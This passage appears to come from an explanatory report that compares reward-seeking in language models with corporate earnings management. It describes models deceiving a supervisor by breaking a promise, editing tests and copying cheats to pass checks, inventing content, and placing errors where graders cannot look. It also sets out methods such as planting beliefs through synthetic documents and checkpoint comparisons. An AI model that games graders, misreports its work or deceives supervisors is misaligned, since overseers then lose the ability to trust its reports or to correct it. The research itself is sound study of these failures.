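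Højmark and colleagues therefore put the beliefs into the model's weights. They had a language model write sets of about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, internal memos and training manuals, with each set treating a certain claim as true. They then trained the model under study to predict this text, much as it had originally been trained on ordinary text. The documents described what a grader or some other party prefers but never showed an AI acting on those preferences, because the model might simply have imitated that behavior.

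Most of the claims concerned harmless matters of programming style in Python. A programmer can build a list with a compact expression called a comprehension or with a longer for-loop, and neither is more correct. If a model learns from the documents that the grader rewards comprehensions and then writes more of them, it may be trying to score well with the grader, or it may have inferred that users like comprehensions too.

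Højmark and colleagues call this second possibility belief transfer, and it spoiled their early experiments. They had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership and then gave it documents saying that European law required comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership must support European law, and wrote comprehensions. Measuring one party at a time made every party look about equally influential.

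Their solution was to put two parties in conflict. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and that users prefer for-loops, and a second copy learns the reverse. Both copies read about both styles in equal amounts, so exposure to the word "comprehension" cannot explain a difference between them. Nor can a wish to serve users, because in each copy the users want the opposite of what the grader wants. If f is a feature of the output, G the grader and D the opposing party, the measure is:

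gap = logit R(G prefers f, D opposes f) − logit R(G opposes f, D prefers f)

R is the share of outputs with the feature, and logit R is the log-odds, ln(R/(1 − R)). A positive gap means that the policy follows the grader over the users. The gap is zero for a policy that responds to neither and negative for one that follows the users.

Højmark and colleagues use log-odds because a difference in percentages shrinks when a behaviour is very rare or very common. A rise from 1% to 10% and a rise from 45% to 54% are both 9 percentage points, but the first multiplies the odds by 11 and raises the log-odds by 2.4, while the second raises the log-odds by 0.36. Log-odds are infinite at 0% and 100%, so they add one imaginary output with the feature and one without it before calculating each rate. If none of 300 outputs has the feature, the rate becomes 1/302.

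### Whether the measurement works

To check that their method didn't always identify the grader, Højmark and colleagues tested it on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, a larger relative of the model in Khursheed and colleagues' experiment. They trained one version to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming problems, the method identified the right party every time. For example, when the grader and users disagreed about comprehensions, the version trained to please the grader wrote them 81 percentage points more often if the grader preferred them than if users did.

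The method did less well on three other sets of coding tasks, where the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on average. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the model. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, and training it to please users had worked less well than the other two training efforts. Their explanation is plausible, since training did move the gap towards users. But it also means that the change in a gap after training is more informative than its absolute size.

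They could check for such a change in two models trained by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Redwood had rewarded the models for code that passed automatic tests, and both had learned to pass by editing the tests. The documents did not mention editing tests. For comprehensions, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Redwood's researchers had independently had the impression that the training affected gpt-oss-120b more deeply.

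A model that had learned only to edit test files would have no reason to switch from for-loops to comprehensions when its beliefs about the grader changed. The results suggest that rewarding cheating taught these models something more general about pleasing graders, at least when they write code, and that one model learned it far better than the other.

### A promise to a supervisor

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints from o3's capability training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks combined, the gap in favour of the grader grew from the early to the late checkpoints, whichever party the grader conflicted with. The gap changed much less when the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership. The growth was clear on short programming problems but uncertain on some of the more complex tasks.

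Code style is harmless, so the researchers repeated the test with honesty. In a coding task called Broken Promises, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then finds that it cannot complete the task without that tool. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards completing tasks by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other had learned the reverse. Each rate in the table comes from about 300 attempts.

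| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Difference | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

The odds of a broken promise were higher when the grader rewarded completion, about twice as high for the early checkpoint and nearly 70 times as high for the late one. A second test, in which the model can falsify reports to avoid a penalty, gave a similar pattern.

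In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues picked out, the late checkpoint recalled that OpenAI's leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It also reasoned that the grader runs tests, which would fail unless it edited the file. It promised never to use the tool and then used it, after describing the plan in its reasoning as "explicit deception". The transcript alone would be open to all the doubts about written reasoning, but the comparison between the two copies shows that beliefs about the grader affected the outcome.

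Selection without representation does not predict this result. A policy with only a rewarded habit of finishing tasks would finish them in both copies. Reading in invented memos and articles that graders like honesty would not make it keep its promises. No reward in the experiment had taught the late checkpoint to behave differently in the two cases, so it must have had some general way of connecting what the grader rewards with what it does. This is the kind of flexibility that separates a manager who reads a new bonus contract from a finance department that repeats last year's figures.

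The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any of the documents, so learning that the grader rewards completion made little difference. Almost all of the effect came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. Perhaps the model already expected graders to reward completed tasks, as most graders in its training presumably did. With the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting point. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much text about honesty made promises more salient, whichever party was supposed to value them.

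### How far the result reaches

None of the o3 checkpoints had gone through safety training, so the 87% does not describe the model that people used. Released models can differ greatly from such checkpoints, as the fall in misaligned actions in the log test shows. The evidence about growth comes from one training run of one model, and from fairly short coding tasks. But Schoen and Nitishinskaya note that written metagaming has also increased during more recent training runs at OpenAI.

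If the documents about the grader were more believable than the ones about leadership, a model might side with the grader for that reason alone. Højmark and colleagues matched the sets for length, tone and variety, but they cannot rule out a difference in believability. They argue that a flaw in the documents cannot explain a change between checkpoints that all read the same text. That is right if the flaw affects every checkpoint equally, but a late checkpoint, which has been graded much more, might find documents about graders easier to believe or remember than an early one did.

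They considered several such explanations, including that late checkpoints are better at absorbing documents in general or remember more because they reason for longer, but found none that accounted for the results. The small changes in conflicts between other parties are evidence against a general improvement in absorbing documents. They are weaker evidence against an improvement specific to documents about graders, but a model that has become more receptive to information about its grader has already moved partway towards reward-seeking.

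Small gaps are harder to interpret than large ones. The researchers had to revise their documents and training method many times before the measurement became reliable, and models sometimes failed to recall the planted beliefs during complex tasks, even when they could state them if asked. A gap near zero could mean that beliefs about what the grader rewards don't influence the model, or that the model didn't recall the planted belief during the task. The method could also stop working on future models that detect that their beliefs have been altered.

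Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular set of inputs. The same model might follow general habits of pleasing users in ordinary conversation but reason about graders when it sees a coding task like those in its training. A measurement on Python problems is therefore weak evidence of how the model argues for an answer about a long article, the setting where Wen and colleagues' raters accepted so many wrong answers.

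Represented intent comes in degrees. It was weak in the early o3 checkpoint and strong in the late one, though only moderate on some tasks where the late checkpoint showed a small gap. It is no longer safe to claim in general that trained policies don't represent their graders, but not every policy does, since the unmodified Kimi K2.5 hardly responded to the grader's preference about comprehensions. Represented intent therefore has to be measured for each model and setting.

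### From awareness to a particular error

The analogy requires more than a policy that represents its grader. The manager who records 2 instead of 5 knows the figure is wrong and chose that account because the auditor will struggle to prove the error. There is evidence for parts of this knowledge and motive in language models, but it comes from different models and situations.

A model's activations sometimes suggest that it represents its own answer as made up. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 received a question about an image that had been replaced with a placeholder, and it described the image in detail anyway. Decoded activations from the description's tokens repeatedly referred to made-up content, but the reply gave no sign of doubt. If the decoding is accurate, the model had information that its answer was false, but it could have had that information without representing anyone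 who might check the answer.

A transcript from Claude Opus 4.8 more closely resembles a manager's choice of which account to misstate. Anthropic screened 780 transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities and found one in which the model faced two requirements that it could not fully satisfy together. The model decided to favour the one that was easier to check, reasoning that a mistake there would certainly lose marks, whereas the grader probably could not verify the other. Managers follow nearly the same rule when they put misstatements in accounts that are hard to audit. But this is a single case, it came from a version of the model without the usual safeguards, and the only evidence of the motive is what the model wrote.

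Højmark and colleagues' experiment provides the causal test that this transcript lacks, but for a different belief. Their documents changed what the model thought the grader *wanted*, which corresponds to G in the manager's calculation, the gain from reaching the target. The choice between accounts depends on d, the chance of detection, and the documents did not vary what the grader could *see*. A policy could respond strongly to the grader's wishes without representing where the grader's checking is weak.

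The same method could test whether a model has the missing belief about what its grader checks. Researchers would train one copy of the model on documents saying that its grader verifies calculations but never looks up citations, and a second copy on documents saying the opposite. If false citations were more common in the first copy and false calculations in the second, the model would be using its belief about the grader to choose where to make errors. Comparing the two copies would matter here too, because documents about careless grading might make a model careless everywhere.

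By itself, a model's awareness of a grader is weak evidence that any particular error was deliberate. Suppose a model shows unspoken awareness of the grader in 5% of episodes and independently makes a hidden error in 20%. Both will still occur together in 1% of episodes, and a reviewer who reads only those episodes will find them incriminating. Anthropic showed that suppressing awareness of the grader made some habits of presentation less common. To call a model's hidden error on a given task deliberate, researchers would need to suppress that model's belief about what the grader can check, repeat the task many times, and find that the error becomes less common while the model's other mistakes do not.

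## Many firms and one model

Accounting researchers infer earnings management from large numbers of firms with different managers, auditors and incentives, because they can't suppress a CFO's belief about the auditors and rerun the financial year. A single policy doesn't offer that variety, but researchers can run experiments on it that no company would allow.

### Estimating normal accruals

Most accruals have ordinary causes. A company that sells more on credit has more unpaid bills at the end of the year, and one with more machinery records more depreciation. Jones proposed in 1991 to predict a firm's accruals from these two causes and to treat the remainder as the manager's choice. *Earnings management*, a textbook chapter, gives the prediction as:

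NDA = α₁(1/A) + α₂ΔREV + α₃PPE

NDA stands for nondiscretionary accruals, the part with ordinary causes, and A is the firm's total assets a year earlier. ΔREV is the change in revenue, and PPE is the gross value of property, plant and equipment. Researchers divide ΔREV, PPE and accruals by A to compare large firms with small ones. They estimate the three coefficients from the same firm's other years and apply them to the year under suspicion. Actual accruals minus NDA give the "discretionary" accruals, the estimate of earnings management.

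Suppose a firm has total assets of 1,000, fixed assets of 500 and revenue growth of 200, and its other years give an α₂ of 0.10 and an α₃ of −0.06. Without the first term, predicted accruals are 0.10 × 0.20 − 0.06 × 0.50, or −1% of assets. If the firm reports accruals of +2% of assets, its discretionary accruals are 3% of assets, or 30.

A manager who records next year's credit sales early raises revenue and accruals together, so Jones's regression excuses some of the extra accruals as growth. Dechow, Sloan and Sweeney (1995) therefore considered a modified version, which subtracts the change in receivables (what customers owe) from the change in revenue in the suspect year:

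NDA = α₁(1/A) + α₂(ΔREV − ΔREC) + α₃PPE

If the example firm's customers owe 80 more than they did a year ago, the prediction falls to −1.8% and discretionary accruals rise to 3.8%. The modified version is better at detecting revenue recorded too early, but it also flags honest growth in credit sales.

In both versions, "discretionary" means whatever the equation does not explain. That can include a strike, an unusual new customer or a sincere forecast that turned out wrong.

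### Weak evidence about one firm

Dechow, Sloan and Sweeney tested the two regressions and three simpler methods on randomly chosen firms, then on the same kind of sample after adding a known amount of manipulation to the accounts. All five methods had little power to detect manipulation of a plausible size, 1% to 5% of total assets.

The textbook chapter repeats much of this work. In its results, the median standard error for a single firm under Jones's regression was 7.3% of total assets. At that level of noise, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect manipulation equal to 5% of assets only about 16% of the time. The manipulation would have to reach about 13% of assets for an even chance of detection, so the test would probably miss the example firm's 3%.

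Averaging over many firms makes manipulation easier to detect because errors that differ from firm to firm tend to cancel. If the estimates for 1,000 independent firms each had a standard error of 7.3%, their average would have a standard error of 0.23%, and average manipulation of 1% of assets would be easy to detect. Researchers can therefore learn that firms with a certain incentive overstate earnings more on average, even though the same method reveals very little about any one firm.

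Averaging across firms does not remove errors that the firms share. Dechow, Sloan and Sweeney found that all five methods produced too many false alarms among firms with extreme financial performance. Such firms have unusual accruals for ordinary business reasons, and a regression fitted to their more normal years wrongly flags these as manipulation. This flaw is serious because managers of troubled firms also have a motive to misstate earnings. Collins, Pungaliya and Vijh, in *The effects of firm growth*, found a similar problem with growing firms in quarterly data and proposed extra terms to correct it.

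In the textbook's replication, Jones's regression flagged 10.3% of randomly chosen firms for suspiciously high accruals, when the test should have flagged 5%. One possible reason for the excess false alarms is that the calculation treats a forecast for a new year as if it were as precise as the fit to the years used to estimate the regression.

### The missing small losses

Another method avoids estimating normal accruals. *Earnings management to avoid earnings decreases and losses* (Burgstahler and Dichev, 1997) looked at how reported profits are distributed across companies and found unusually few small losses and unusually many small profits. Small decreases in profit were also rarer than expected, and small increases more common.

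The following invented figures show how the inference works.

| Reported result, as a share of the company's market value | Companies | Expected from a smooth distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of 1–2% | 300 | 300 |
| Loss of 0–1% | 200 | 367 |
| Profit of 0–1% | 600 | 433 |
| Profit of 1–2% | 500 | 500 |

The gap suggests that about 167 companies turned a small loss into a small profit, but it doesn't show which ones. Of the 600 companies with small profits, 433 would have had them anyway, so one picked at random has only a 28% chance of having turned a loss into a profit.

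Durtschi and Easton (2005), in *Earnings Management?*, objected that the gap could arise without manipulation. Researchers usually divide profit by something like the share price to make companies comparable, but investors may value loss-making companies differently. Suppose one company loses 10 cents a share and trades at $5, while another earns 10 cents and trades at $20. Dividing by price gives −2% and +0.5%, which puts the loss further from zero than the profit. Sample selection rules can also remove more companies from one side of zero than from the other. They concluded that the shape of the distribution is not in itself evidence of earnings management.

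Others have defended the original interpretation. *The shapes of scaled earnings histograms are not due to scaling* uses matched pairs of observations to avoid the selection problem, and looks at irregularities in reported earnings per share. Degiannakis and colleagues (2023) estimated what earnings would have been without discretionary accruals and found no gap at zero. Part of that result may be an artifact of the method, because if the accrual estimates are as noisy as Jones's regression, subtracting them would blur a narrow gap whatever had caused it.

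The best reply uses differences between companies. Burgstahler and Chuk (2015) point out that the 1997 study also found that the size of the gap varied with the costs and benefits of meeting the benchmark. Managers who weigh those costs and benefits would produce this pattern, whereas a quirk of the division would produce it only by coincidence.

### A thousand answers from one policy

If every company had the same CFO, auditor and bonus plan, researchers could not learn whether bonus plans affect misstatement, no matter how many companies they studied. Answers from a single policy have much the same limitation because one training run produced them all, even though they can differ a great deal from question to question.

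Suppose developers want to know how often a certain training method leads to hidden errors. They train three models separately with this method and collect 1,000 answers from each. Answers from the same run resemble one another because they come from the same weights. Survey statisticians have a standard formula for this situation:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of answers, m is the number from each run, and ρ is the correlation between answers from the same run. With ρ = 0.05, the result is 3,000/50.95, so for a claim about the training method, the 3,000 answers contain as much information as about 59 independent ones.

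If hidden errors make up 30% of answers on average, even a correlation as small as 0.05 means that the rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, so rates of 20%, 30% and 40% in three runs would not be unusual. Treating all 3,000 answers as independent gives a margin of error of 1.6 points. Treating them as equivalent to 59 independent answers gives about 12 points, and even that assumes the developers already know the correlation, which they can hardly estimate from three runs.

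| Training runs | Answers per run | Total answers | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 20 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 59 |
| 3 | 100,000 | 300,000 | 60 |
| 30 | 100 | 3,000 | 504 |

Collecting a hundred times as many answers from the same three models adds almost no information, while spreading the original 3,000 answers over 30 runs makes them more than eight times as informative. The formula also overstates the strength of the developers' evidence if all their runs start from the same checkpoint, because those runs share everything the model learned before reward training. The result may therefore not hold for the same method applied to a different model.

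None of this matters for a claim about one deployed model. If developers want to know how often that model makes hidden errors, the effects of luck in its training are part of what they want to measure. A random sample of 1,000 questions from its ordinary use will give the rate to within about 3 percentage points. The questions need to be different, because ten answers to each of 100 questions, with a correlation of 0.5 between answers to the same question, give only as much precision as about 182 independent answers. Similarly, an auditor can use a large sample of a company's invoices to settle whether that company's invoices are in order, but not whether bonus plans cause misstatement.

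Højmark and colleagues' test of promises to a supervisor included about 300 attempts under each set of beliefs. These attempts are ample evidence about the late o3 checkpoint in that task, but they all come from one training run, so they are much weaker evidence about reinforcement learning in general.

### What researchers can do with a model

The comparison so far favours firms, but a single model can also vary far more than a single manager would. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using tools, on programming problems in which one test was wrong. A correct program would fail that test, and the instructions forbade special tricks to pass it. Among agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, 7% cheated when they worked alone, and 94% cheated when they worked in teams and saw a teammate's cheat marked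 as accepted.

The weights were identical in both conditions. Even a single sentence had a large effect. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated after reading that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Only 4 of 68 cheated in a team condition with no such sentence and no earlier work to look at. As with reward-seeking, a rate measured in one setting may be badly wrong for another. This variation is also useful, because researchers can change one detail of a model's situation and keep everything else fixed, which they cannot do with a manager, who would remember the first version.

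Researchers can vary the prompt to see how a finished policy responds. To find out what training did to it, they can save checkpoints along the way or retrain from the starting checkpoint with a different reward. Accounting researchers cannot rerun a company's history with a different bonus plan, and the nearest thing they have is an outside shock. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Peer Pressure in Corporate Earnings Management* (2022) describes two. In one, many mutual funds had to sell a company's stock at the same time and its price collapsed. In the other, the SEC ran an experiment that exposed certain companies to a greater threat from short sellers, who profit when a share price falls and so have reason to look for exaggerated profits. Those companies significantly reduced their earnings management.

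Retraining can achieve more with far fewer subjects. Suppose researchers train five pairs of models. Both models in a pair start from the same checkpoint and train on the same questions in the same order, but one is rewarded for approval and the other for correctness. If the approval-trained model makes more hidden errors in all five pairs, the probability of that happening by luck is 1 in 32. The proper use of the thousand answers from each model is to measure that model's error rate accurately. Wen and colleagues made the same kind of comparison between rewards, and repeating their full training runs would show how much the difference varies.

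Cost is the main obstacle to studying many training runs. For the largest models there may be only one run to study. Comparing an early and a late checkpoint from that run is more like comparing two annual reports from one company than comparing two companies. It can show that behaviour changed during training, but another run might have gone differently.

### Firms that copy each other

Firms are not fully independent either, because managers read the news about their competitors. *Evidence on Contagion in Earnings Management* (Kedia, Koh and Rajgopal, 2015) examined whether companies became more likely to begin misstating their accounts after another company announced a restatement, which is a correction of earlier accounts. The study covered 2,376 restatements from 1997 to 2008 and left out corrections that raised profit.

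The obvious alternative explanation is that companies in one industry face the same pressures. To address this, Kedia and colleagues used the delay before a misstatement becomes public, which averaged 2.6 years. They separately counted companies that began misstating during the delay, because those companies could not have learned from the announcement.

In the late 1990s, a company was about 15% more likely to start misstating its accounts if its industry had a high rate of recent restatements (at the 75th percentile) than if the rate was low (at the 25th). From 2000 to 2002, the difference was 11%. Only 2.4% of companies began misstating in an average year, so a relative increase of 15% raises the rate to about 2.8%.

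Companies tended to misstate the same type of account that their peers had recently restated. Of the 461 companies that began misstating revenue, 241 did so within a year of a revenue restatement by another company in their industry. That share is hard to interpret on its own, because revenue restatements were common enough that many companies would have had a recent one in their industry.

The pattern disappeared when the SEC took action against the restating company or shareholders sued it. It also disappeared between 2003 and 2005, after the Sarbanes–Oxley Act tightened American accounting law, and then returned within industries from 2006 to 2008. Managers who use a competitor's experience to update their estimate of the penalty would be expected to behave this way. Companies in the same metropolitan area also seemed to influence each other before 2003. Neighbours are often in different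 industries, so they had less to learn from each other about techniques than about consequences.

The sample includes only companies that eventually admitted a misstatement, and some of these may have made honest mistakes. The estimates may also be less precise than reported. Kedia and colleagues allowed for correlation between different years of the same company, but the recent restatement rate is much the same for every company in an industry. Companies in an industry are therefore a little like answers from one training run, though the loss of independent information is usually smaller. With a correlation of 0.05 within each industry, 1,000 companies spread evenly over 50 industries would provide about as much information as 513 independent ones.

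According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog article, companies unaffected by either of the two shocks changed their earnings management in the same direction as affected companies in their peer group. Shared pressures are a less likely explanation here, because the original change came from outside.

### Agents that copy each other

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to see whether cheating would spread in a similar way. Each agent could see the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. Each network included one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On one of the two programming problems, the share of cheating agents grew from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents posted no warnings. On the other problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

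The difference between 44% and 2% is partly correlational, since Vaid chose the first cheater but not the later ones. Stronger evidence comes from experiments that changed only the shared record. One accepted cheat in the record raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% among gpt-5.6-luna agents, and from 9% to 86% among agents using the older gpt-4.1.

These effects are far larger than anything Kedia and colleagues found, but the agents were also far less independent than managers. All the agents that Vaid observed in the networks ran on the same model, so they had the same habits and blind spots before they exchanged any code. In a group of 256 managers, each would have had their own career and their own experience of auditors. Sharing an auditor or a board member can create some of the same dependence among managers, but they still think separately. The agents' influence on one another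 is closer to one policy responding to its own earlier output than to many individuals persuading each other.

The influence also seems to last only as long as its source stays in the agent's context. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem 70% of the time if they stayed in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes from the first, the difference shrank to 39% against 32%. The weights had not changed, so only the notes carried over, whereas a CFO who has watched a competitor get away with something will still know about it next year.

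Punishment deterred the agents less than the companies. In one experiment, the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the cheating agent had been penalized. Copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Vaid suggests that the record gives agents a method as well as permission. Every correct program failed the faulty test, and the teammate's code showed a way to pass it. Managers seldom need to be shown a method, because they already know how to lower a bad-debt estimate.

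Vaid counts 20,111 agents across 17 experiments, but 16,129 of them ran on gpt-5.6-luna. That is a large sample for a claim about that model on these problems, though for a claim about language models in general the sample size is closer to eight, the number of models Vaid tested. Five of those came from OpenAI. One of the other three, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw a teammate's accepted cheat.

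## Telling trained misleading from honest difficulty

Figures that are hard to check are often hard to get right, so honest errors also gather in hard-to-audit accounts. A company that has sold to the same customers for twenty years can estimate its bad debts well, and its auditor can test the estimate against their payment history. When the company starts selling to customers in a new country, its estimate gets worse and the auditor has less evidence to test it against.

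A model's undetected errors can also be heavily concentrated on difficult questions without any reward having caused the pattern. Suppose a model that nobody has trained for approval gets 10% of easy questions and 50% of difficult ones wrong. Raters catch 90% of its errors on the easy questions but only 40% on the difficult ones. Given 100 questions of each kind, the model makes 60 errors, 50 of them on difficult questions. Raters miss 31 of these errors, 30 of them on difficult questions.

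A question is sometimes hard to answer even though the answer is easy to check. Finding the factors of a large number is hard, for example, but anyone can check them by multiplying. Liang and colleagues' shopping assistant had the opposite situation. It could easily get its claims right by reading a product table, but the shopper could not see the table to check them. Difficulty is therefore a poor explanation for false claims about that table, just as it is when a manager hears that a customer is bankrupt and still records the debt as collectible. But most bad-debt estimates and most arguments about long articles are hard for everyone, so the location of the errors in them is little evidence of their cause.

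### Errors without a motive

Dechow and Dichev (2002), in *The Quality of Accruals and Earnings*, measured the size of estimation errors in accruals, whatever their cause. They worked with changes in working capital, which is mainly unsold stock and what customers owe, minus what the company owes its suppliers. For each company, they estimated the equation:

ΔWC = b₀ + b₁CF(last year) + b₂CF(this year) + b₃CF(next year) + e

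ΔWC is this year's change in working capital, CF is cash flow from operations, and e is the part of ΔWC that the cash flows do not explain. A sale on credit raises working capital this year and cash next year, so accurate accruals should match cash flows. If a company estimates that it will collect 98 and collects 95, the missing 3 tends to end up in e, whether the manager misjudged the customers or lied about them.

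Companies with more volatile accruals and earnings had larger unexplained parts. This is consistent with much of the error coming from the difficulty of forecasting, but managers of volatile businesses may also have more reason to smooth profits. McNichols (2002), in *Discussion of the quality of accruals and earnings*, found evidence of measurement error in the equation, so some of the unexplained part may not be estimation error.

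### Ball's objection

In 2013 the accounting researcher Ray Ball attacked the belief that earnings management is "rife". He accepted that it happens, pointing out that "People have been tried and convicted" (quoted in Cready, 2022, *Accounting Research's "Flat Earth" Problem*), but complained that researchers infer it too readily. Brennan (2021), in *Connecting earnings management to the real World*, quotes Ball's description of the literature as "dismally unscientific" and adds that researchers cannot observe what managers intend.

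*Distinguishing accruals-based from real-based earnings management* (Gerakos, Rabe and Resutek, 2025) summarizes Ball's reasons. Studies imply implausibly large amounts of manipulation, and many of their assumptions are unreasonable. Academics also claim to find distortions that auditors apparently miss, although auditors have much better information and good reason to look.

The point about auditors is weaker than it seems. The auditors in Nelson and colleagues' study had noticed every attempt they described and let more than half pass, so a clean audit report doesn't mean the auditor saw nothing. But those auditors had worked in the client's offices and argued with its staff, so their experience doesn't support relying on a regression that uses only published accounts.

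Later work supports Ball on the amounts. Companies with high accruals tend to earn less afterwards. *Why Do Accruals Predict Earnings?* (Lewellen and Resutek, 2018) found that high accruals also predict strong sales growth, more competition and a long-lasting fall in profits. Many researchers have taken the lower earnings as a sign that earlier profits were overstated, but an accounting error should lower profit only when it reverses. A long decline fits better with a successful product that attracts rivals. Inventory and unpaid customer bills grow while sales boom, and margins shrink when the competitors arrive. An earlier version of the work estimated that only about 4 cents of each extra dollar of accruals might be earnings management, according to Tuck School of Business' *Should We Be Afraid of Accruals?*.

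Bertomeu, Cheynel and colleagues reached a similar view with a different method. In theory, managers can bias their reports more when investors are unsure what the managers want. Using share prices, earnings and restatements, the researchers estimated that this uncertainty is generally small.

Cready accepts much of Ball's criticism but doubts that better tests of whether earnings management exists would help. Almost everyone already believes that some companies do it, so we would learn nothing from another test that confirms it. The important question is how much they do it. Studies of trained models also need to measure the size of the effect, because with enough raters they will find that almost any training run changed the number of hidden errors a little.

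### Goodwill that stayed on the books

In *Evidence on the Use of Unverifiable Estimates in Required Goodwill Impairment*, Ramanna and Watts (2012) compare two explanations of the same behaviour. Under an American standard issued in 2001, a company must regularly estimate what its goodwill is worth and write it down if that is less than the recorded figure. The value depends partly on what managers will do in future, so an auditor can't verify the estimate. If it proves too high, the manager can blame the economy.

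The body that wrote the standard expected managers to use these estimates to convey what they privately knew about future cash flows, but Ramanna and Watts expected managers to use them to benefit themselves.

They looked for companies whose goodwill had probably lost value. A company qualified if its market value had once been above its recorded net assets but was later below them at the end of two consecutive years. They found 124 such cases between 2003 and 2006. In 86 of them (69%), the company wrote down no goodwill in the second year.

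Managers who kept the goodwill because they knew better than the market should have been buying shares, for themselves or through company buybacks. If they were instead protecting themselves, write-downs should have been rarer where they would hurt the managers, for example by reducing a bonus or breaching the terms of a loan.

| | No write-down | Write-down |
|---|---|---|
| Company or insiders were net buyers of its shares | 42% | 39% |
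| Annual report was hard to read | 78% | 59% |
| Loan terms depended on profit or net worth | 78% | 63% |
| CEO received a cash bonus | 57% | 39% |
| Stock exchange could delist the company over its accounts | 51% | 53% |

Share buying hardly differed between companies that took a write-down and those that did not. Share returns over the following year were also similar among the 96 companies with full data, with a median of 13.3% for companies that took a write-down and 12.4% for those that did not. Annual reports were harder to read at the companies without write-downs, whereas one would expect managers with good news to write more clearly. Bonuses and restrictive loan terms were also more common at these companies.

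In the regressions, write-downs were smaller under long-serving CEOs, who are more likely to have made the acquisition themselves. They were also smaller at companies whose other assets were hard to value, again matching the concentration pattern. In this sample, though, the stock market provided separate evidence that the figures were too high.

The contrast between private information and personal motives is uncertain. With 86 companies in one group and 38 in the other, each difference in the table has a margin of error of nearly 20 percentage points. The 18-point difference in bonuses is significant at the 10% level that Ramanna and Watts used, but not at the 5% level. The true difference in share buying could be zero or as large as the difference in bonuses. Bonuses were significant in only four of the eight regressions, and loan terms in two.

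Ramanna and Watts knew that their measures of private information might be too crude, so they tried some of them on companies under the previous standard. There, buybacks were more common among companies that took no write-down (36%) than among those that did (22%). The buyback measure can evidently detect something, as Wen and colleagues' probe did on the sleeper agent, but a measure that works in one setting may not work in another.

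Long-serving CEOs may also take small write-downs because they sincerely overrate the businesses they bought. An optimistic CEO should want to buy shares too, but managers of a struggling company may have no cash to spare.

These companies were unusually troubled, so the 69% figure does not describe goodwill in general. *How Good is Goodwill Accounting?* (Beatty, Liao and Weber, 2025) compared the growth of goodwill with that of other acquired intangible assets from 2010 to 2020 and found no evidence of runaway inflation in goodwill.

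Share purchases are useful because they provide evidence from outside the accounts of what managers believe. Liang and colleagues used multiple-choice questions for the same purpose, to estimate their shopping assistant's beliefs without relying on its sales talk.

### Errors that come back

An overstated accrual has to reverse. Dechow, Hutton and colleagues (2012) based a test on this in *Detecting Earnings Management*. A researcher who has some idea of when the reversal should come can look for unusually high accruals in the suspect year and unusually low ones later. Growth may also raise accruals in the suspect year, but it need not lower them again at the expected time.

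Adding the reversal increased the power of the tests by around 40%. That is a large gain, but the earlier tests were weak. The test based on the Jones model, for example, detected manipulation by a single firm only 16% of the time, and a 40% improvement would raise this to about 22%.

Gerakos and colleagues use reversals to identify the kind of earnings management. A low bad-debt estimate leads to a higher accrual expense the next year, whereas a cut in advertising leads to lost sales and less cash. Among companies that reported a small rise in profit without any growth in sales, a mixture of 65% accruals and 35% real actions fitted the data best. So someone who doubts the size of earlier estimates of earnings management can still find signs of it in a well-chosen group of companies.

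A reversal shows that the earlier estimate was wrong, but not whether the manager knew it at the time. A manager who was sincerely optimistic takes the same extra loss the next year as one who knew better. To tell them apart, researchers need more evidence, such as timing. There is no obvious reason for honest forecasting errors to cluster in years when a bonus is just within reach.

If a policy argues that an article supports answer B when it supports answer A, nothing forces that error to reverse through a later answer that is worse by the same amount. Some errors are exposed in use, as when a program crashes or a shopper finds that a new television lacks 8K resolution, but an invented citation may never be exposed. Even when a program fails, the failure doesn't affect the policy that wrote it unless developers feed the result back into training.

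The manager in the earlier example needed larger and larger overstatements, and unpaid bills eventually forced a choice between admitting the error and hiding it. A policy can make the same hidden error every day without ever facing that choice. Researchers must therefore look for such errors themselves, by having experts check a random sample of answers with much more time and information than the raters had.

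### The same questions before and after training

Managed accruals are hard to detect mainly because researchers don't know what determines normal accruals (Breuer and Schütt 2021). For a trained policy, researchers can use the starting checkpoint as an approximate baseline. They can ask the model the same questions before and after reward training, so differences in the questions can't explain any change in its errors.

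The questions need known answers, and the policy needs enough information to work them out. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, it usually lacked that information. To compare errors raters can check with errors they can't, researchers should also match the two sets of questions for difficulty. One way is to have the starting checkpoint answer every question 20 times, then pair questions across the sets that have similar success rates.

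Researchers should then collect fresh answers for the comparison itself. Otherwise they may mistake luck for an effect of training. Suppose they keep only the questions that the checkpoint got wrong on a single attempt. If it normally answers each of those questions correctly half the time, its score on them will rise from 0% to about 50% on the next attempt, even without any training in between.

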